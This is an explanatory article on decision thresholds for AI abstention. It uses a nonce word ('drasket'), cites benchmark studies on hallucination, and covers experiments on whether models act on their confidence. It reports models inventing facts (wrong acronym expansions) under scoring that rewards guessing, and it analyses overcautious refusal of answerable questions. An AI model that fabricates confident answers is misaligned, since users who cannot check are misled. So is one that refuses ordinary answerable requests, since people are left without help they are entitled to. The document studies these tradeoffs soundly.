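With *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. A model with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.5 points on average by answering. If its chance is 70%, it loses 0.5 points on average, so it should abstain. Kang and colleagues used these same scores when they trained an image classifier to abstain.

Engineers call this a *reject option*. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites two early papers on it by C. K. Chow, one from 1957 on character recognition and one from 1970 on the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.2 for rejecting an item and 1 for an error. The machine should then choose a label only if that label's probability exceeds 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. The threshold is the same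 in the case above because abstaining loses 1 point compared with a right answer and a wrong answer loses 5, which is also a ratio of 0.2.

In practice, abstaining is rarely worth zero. If it is worth *a* points, the threshold becomes (a + c) / (b + c). A refusal that leaves someone stuck might be worth −1, which lowers the threshold in the example to 0.6. A clarifying question that usually leads to a right answer might be worth 0.5, which raises the threshold to 0.9. A model should therefore guess less often when it has a good alternative.

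### Five requests about a nonce word

The rule uses the probability that an answer is right, so it applies only to requests whose answers can be factually right or wrong. Five requests involving "drasket" show when it applies.

| Request | What would make a response right | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Give the plural of "drasket" | English grammar | Improvise |
| Guess what "drasket" suggests | Nothing, since the user wants an impression | A labelled guess |
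| Translate a Jabberwocky passage about draskets | The original text, if there is one | Improvise, and mark the doubtful details |
| Say which illness drasket treats | A medical fact | Search, and abstain if the search finds nothing |
| Delete the old draskets from a folder | What the user meant | A clarifying question |

The plural of "drasket" has a right answer, which the model can work out from grammar. "Draskets" is very likely to be right and a mistake would do little harm, so the model should just answer. If several forms are plausible, as with the past tense of "spling", it can give more than one.

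The second request has no right answer, but refusing it would be unhelpful. The model could say that it doesn't know the word, but that the word sounds like a name for a kind of basket. Without that caveat, the user might mistake the guess for a definition and repeat it.

The translation falls in between. Someone playing a word game only wants a sensible story, but someone trying to recover a damaged document wants the original. In Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's tests, the models often recovered the gist but changed important details, for example by turning a player's mediocre years into steady growth. For the damaged document, the model should translate and point out which details it filled in.

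A user who asks a medical question about "drasket" may act on the answer, and if no such drug exists, any description of it will be wrong. But the word could also be a new product, a foreign brand name or a misspelling, so the model should search first. If it finds nothing, it can say so and ask where the user saw the name. It may also ask whether the user meant a similar drug, but it should not describe that drug as though it were drasket.

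In the last request, the model doesn't know what the user had in mind. The user does, so asking is quick and very likely to work. The model should look at the folder first, because the files may have "drasket" in their names. If the task were only to move files to another folder, the model could make a reasonable assumption and state it, but deleting the wrong files could do permanent damage.

### Arguments for caution and for answering

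People who ask about an unfamiliar term are often the least able to check the answer, and an invented definition can read just as smoothly as a real one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for, and all three got it wrong. One said "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third said "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A wrong acronym may do little harm, but an assistant that guesses the same way about a drug could give a wrong dose. If it says it doesn't recognise the term, the user can at least ask someone else.

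A model that refused every unknown word would be useless for much of ordinary language. People coin words, borrow them from other languages and misspell them, and a good listener can still work out what they mean. Most words that a model doesn't recognise in real use do have a meaning, and may be surnames, dialect words, or the names of recent products or rare diseases. A model that refused unfamiliar terms would most often fail patients with rare diseases, who may already have met doctors who had never heard of their condition and who have few other places to ask.

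The reply "there is no such disease" is a factual claim, so it has to meet the same threshold as any other answer. "I don't recognise that name" is safer because it makes no claim about whether the disease exists.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the case for answering is strongest for requests about form, impressions and context, and the case for caution is strongest for facts that the user can't check. They do conflict when someone asks for a fact about a term that could be either rare or non-existent, since a model that is more cautious about non-existent terms will usually be more cautious about rare ones too, and vice versa.

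### How many abstentions are warranted

Suppose users send a model 1,000 queries, 50 of them about things that do not exist. Suppose the model abstains on 80% of those 50 and on 10% of the other 950.

| | Abstains | Answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not exist | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Exists | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the model's 135 abstentions (30%) concern things that do not exist. The other 95 concern real things, though some of these abstentions may also be sensible, because the model might not have known the answer. A user therefore cannot conclude that something is imaginary because this model abstains.

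This happens because far more of the queries concern real things than non-existent ones. If half of the 1,000 queries concerned non-existent things, the same model would abstain 450 times, and 400 of those abstentions (89%) would be warranted. A test with many invented items can make a model's abstentions look much more reliable than they would be in everyday use.

Suppose the developers make the model more cautious, so it abstains on 90% of non-existent things and 20% of real ones. It invents facts about five fewer things but abstains on 95 more real ones. With 1 point for a right answer and −4 for a wrong one, avoiding five inventions saves 20 points. If the model would have been right about a share *q* of the 95, abstaining on them loses 95 × (5q − 4) points. The change is worthwhile only if *q* is below about 84%. Developers therefore need to know how accurate the model would have been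 on the questions it now declines, which a hallucination rate doesn't measure.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under the rule, *c* and the threshold are then both 0, so any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models keep inventing facts partly because developers optimise them for such scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts.

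The 2026 version of the paper illustrates this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without instructions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. With a penalty of 4 points per error, GPT-5-mini would score −67 per 100 questions and o4-mini −287. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy without instructions was due to abstaining.

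Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating in each question that the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*, and that an error carries a penalty of t / (1 − t). This is the threshold rule with *b* = 1, solved for *c*. A threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3, and 0.9 means a penalty of 9. They want to add this to existing benchmarks because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while many other benchmarks reward guessing.

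"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining leads models to invent some facts even if the training text contains no errors. A model can learn grammar and spelling because they follow patterns that recur throughout the text, but birthdays follow no such pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. This helps explain why a model can form the plural of a made-up drug name like "drasket" but has no pattern to tell it which illness the drug treats.

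*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents two other explanations alongside this account. It cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, and it says that training on human ratings rewards answers that people like, including answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that if reward models favour confident, detailed answers, they encourage detailed inventions. If these explanations are right, changing the benchmarks would remove only one cause.

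Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that language models inevitably invent answers. They point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else. Their argument is fair if abstaining doesn't count as an error, though such a system would be far less useful than a language model.

Guessing improves benchmark scores, but the argument doesn't establish how much of the guessing in current models comes from efforts to raise those scores. Kang and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 give some evidence that scoring matters, because changing the reward for abstaining changed whether the model guessed. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties and still guess when it doesn't.

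### Whether models act on their confidence

Stating a threshold is useful only if a model can compare its confidence with that threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice with four options. They first measured each model's confidence in its answer from the probabilities it gave each option, then asked the questions again with abstaining as a fifth option.

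GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, as if wrong answers were penalised a little over three times as much as right ones were rewarded. The prompt probably contributed to this caution, since it included the advice that it is better to be safe than sorry.

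The researchers then changed the confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B by adding a vector to its internal state. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered the signal and 7.0% when they raised it. This is good evidence that the vector affects the decision to abstain, but weaker evidence that confidence does. The researchers made the vector by comparing questions where the best answer was far ahead of the abstain option with questions where it was not, so the vector may partly represent a preference for answering.

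In the last part of the study, the researchers instructed the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given percentage. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not follow it exactly. When its confidence was 80%, GPT-4o abstained about half the time even though the threshold was 46%. Gemma hardly abstained until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the instruction and chose the one that worked best.

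Acting on confidence also doesn't guarantee good decisions. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Accuracy rose by only about five percentage points, so it must have declined many questions that it could have answered correctly. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives similar results for 2,000 SimpleQA questions. GPT-4o abstained on 85% of those it had previously got wrong, but also on 65% of those it had got right. For Gemma 4 31B without reasoning, the figures were 17% and 14%, so its abstentions were a poor guide to which answers would have been wrong.

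Results from other studies differ on how well models respond to stated penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for an error from 0 to 100. Models gave useful estimates of their confidence but mostly failed to abstain when the penalty made answering not worth the risk. One possible reason is that the models had to work out for themselves how confident they needed to be, which is about 99% for a penalty of 100. However, Kalai and colleagues stated the reward for abstaining in their main experiment and report that a small check with error penalties gave similar results.

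In that experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more on SimpleQA as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A simple check helped, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. With a penalty of 1, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55. Without a stated scoring rule, the same check lowered its ordinary accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, which gives developers a reason not to use it.

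Training can make a model follow thresholds better. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) explain why an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed. The training method takes the rewards for several answers to the same question, subtracts their average from each, and divides by their standard deviation. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets −4, the average is −1.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5, so the rewards become 1 and −1. They also become 1 and −1 if the wrong answer gets −9. The model therefore cannot learn from such a pair that one error is worse than the other.

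He and colleagues left out the division and capped the largest penalties. They trained a small Qwen3 model this way and tested it on eight benchmarks. When they raised the target accuracy in the prompt from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had clearly learned to respond to the target, though its accuracy still fell short of 90%.

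### Why confidence may fail on nonce words

None of these experiments used nonce words. Kumaran and colleagues' questions all had a right answer among the options, and seeing the options seems to have affected the model's confidence. In Gemma, the researchers could predict confidence from the model's internal state after it had read the options, but hardly at all from its state just before. A question like "Which illness does drasket treat?" offers no options, so confidence may form differently or not at all.

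A model's confidence may also take the question's premise for granted. The probability of being right has two parts:

P(right) = P(the thing exists) × P(right, if it exists)

Suppose the name of a made-up drug ends like the names of several real antibiotics. If the drug existed, it would probably treat infections, and the probability of that might be 0.9. If the chance that the drug exists is only 0.05, the answer that it treats infections has a 0.045 probability of being right. A model whose confidence reflected only the 0.9 would answer even if it were meant to abstain whenever its confidence was below 0.8.

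A model might say every time that a drasket is a kind of basket because the two words have similar endings. Comparing two of its answers would not reliably catch this mistake. Agreement between answers shows that the model has a stable tendency, which could come from knowledge or just from the form of the word.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with the exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. Kumaran and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's overconfidence using 1,000 other questions from the same dataset, but the same correction might not work for invented words.

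A model may have information that a question is unanswerable but use too little of it. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a Qwen model leaned towards answering 11% of unanswerable questions, the lowest share of any model tested, and a Gemma model had the highest, at 41%. The tests did not include nonce words, for which the share could be higher or lower.

Researchers could use nonce words to test whether a model answers only when its chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold. If "drasket" names nothing, any factual answer about it has no chance of being right, so a model that followed this rule would abstain at every threshold above zero. Suppose the model is asked what illness the drug "drasket" treats. If it named an illness at a threshold of 50% but abstained at 90%, it would be acting as though its chance of being right was between the two. This would measure how much false confidence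 an invented word produces. Repeating the test with rare real drugs would show whether the model could become more cautious about "drasket" without also refusing questions about real drugs.
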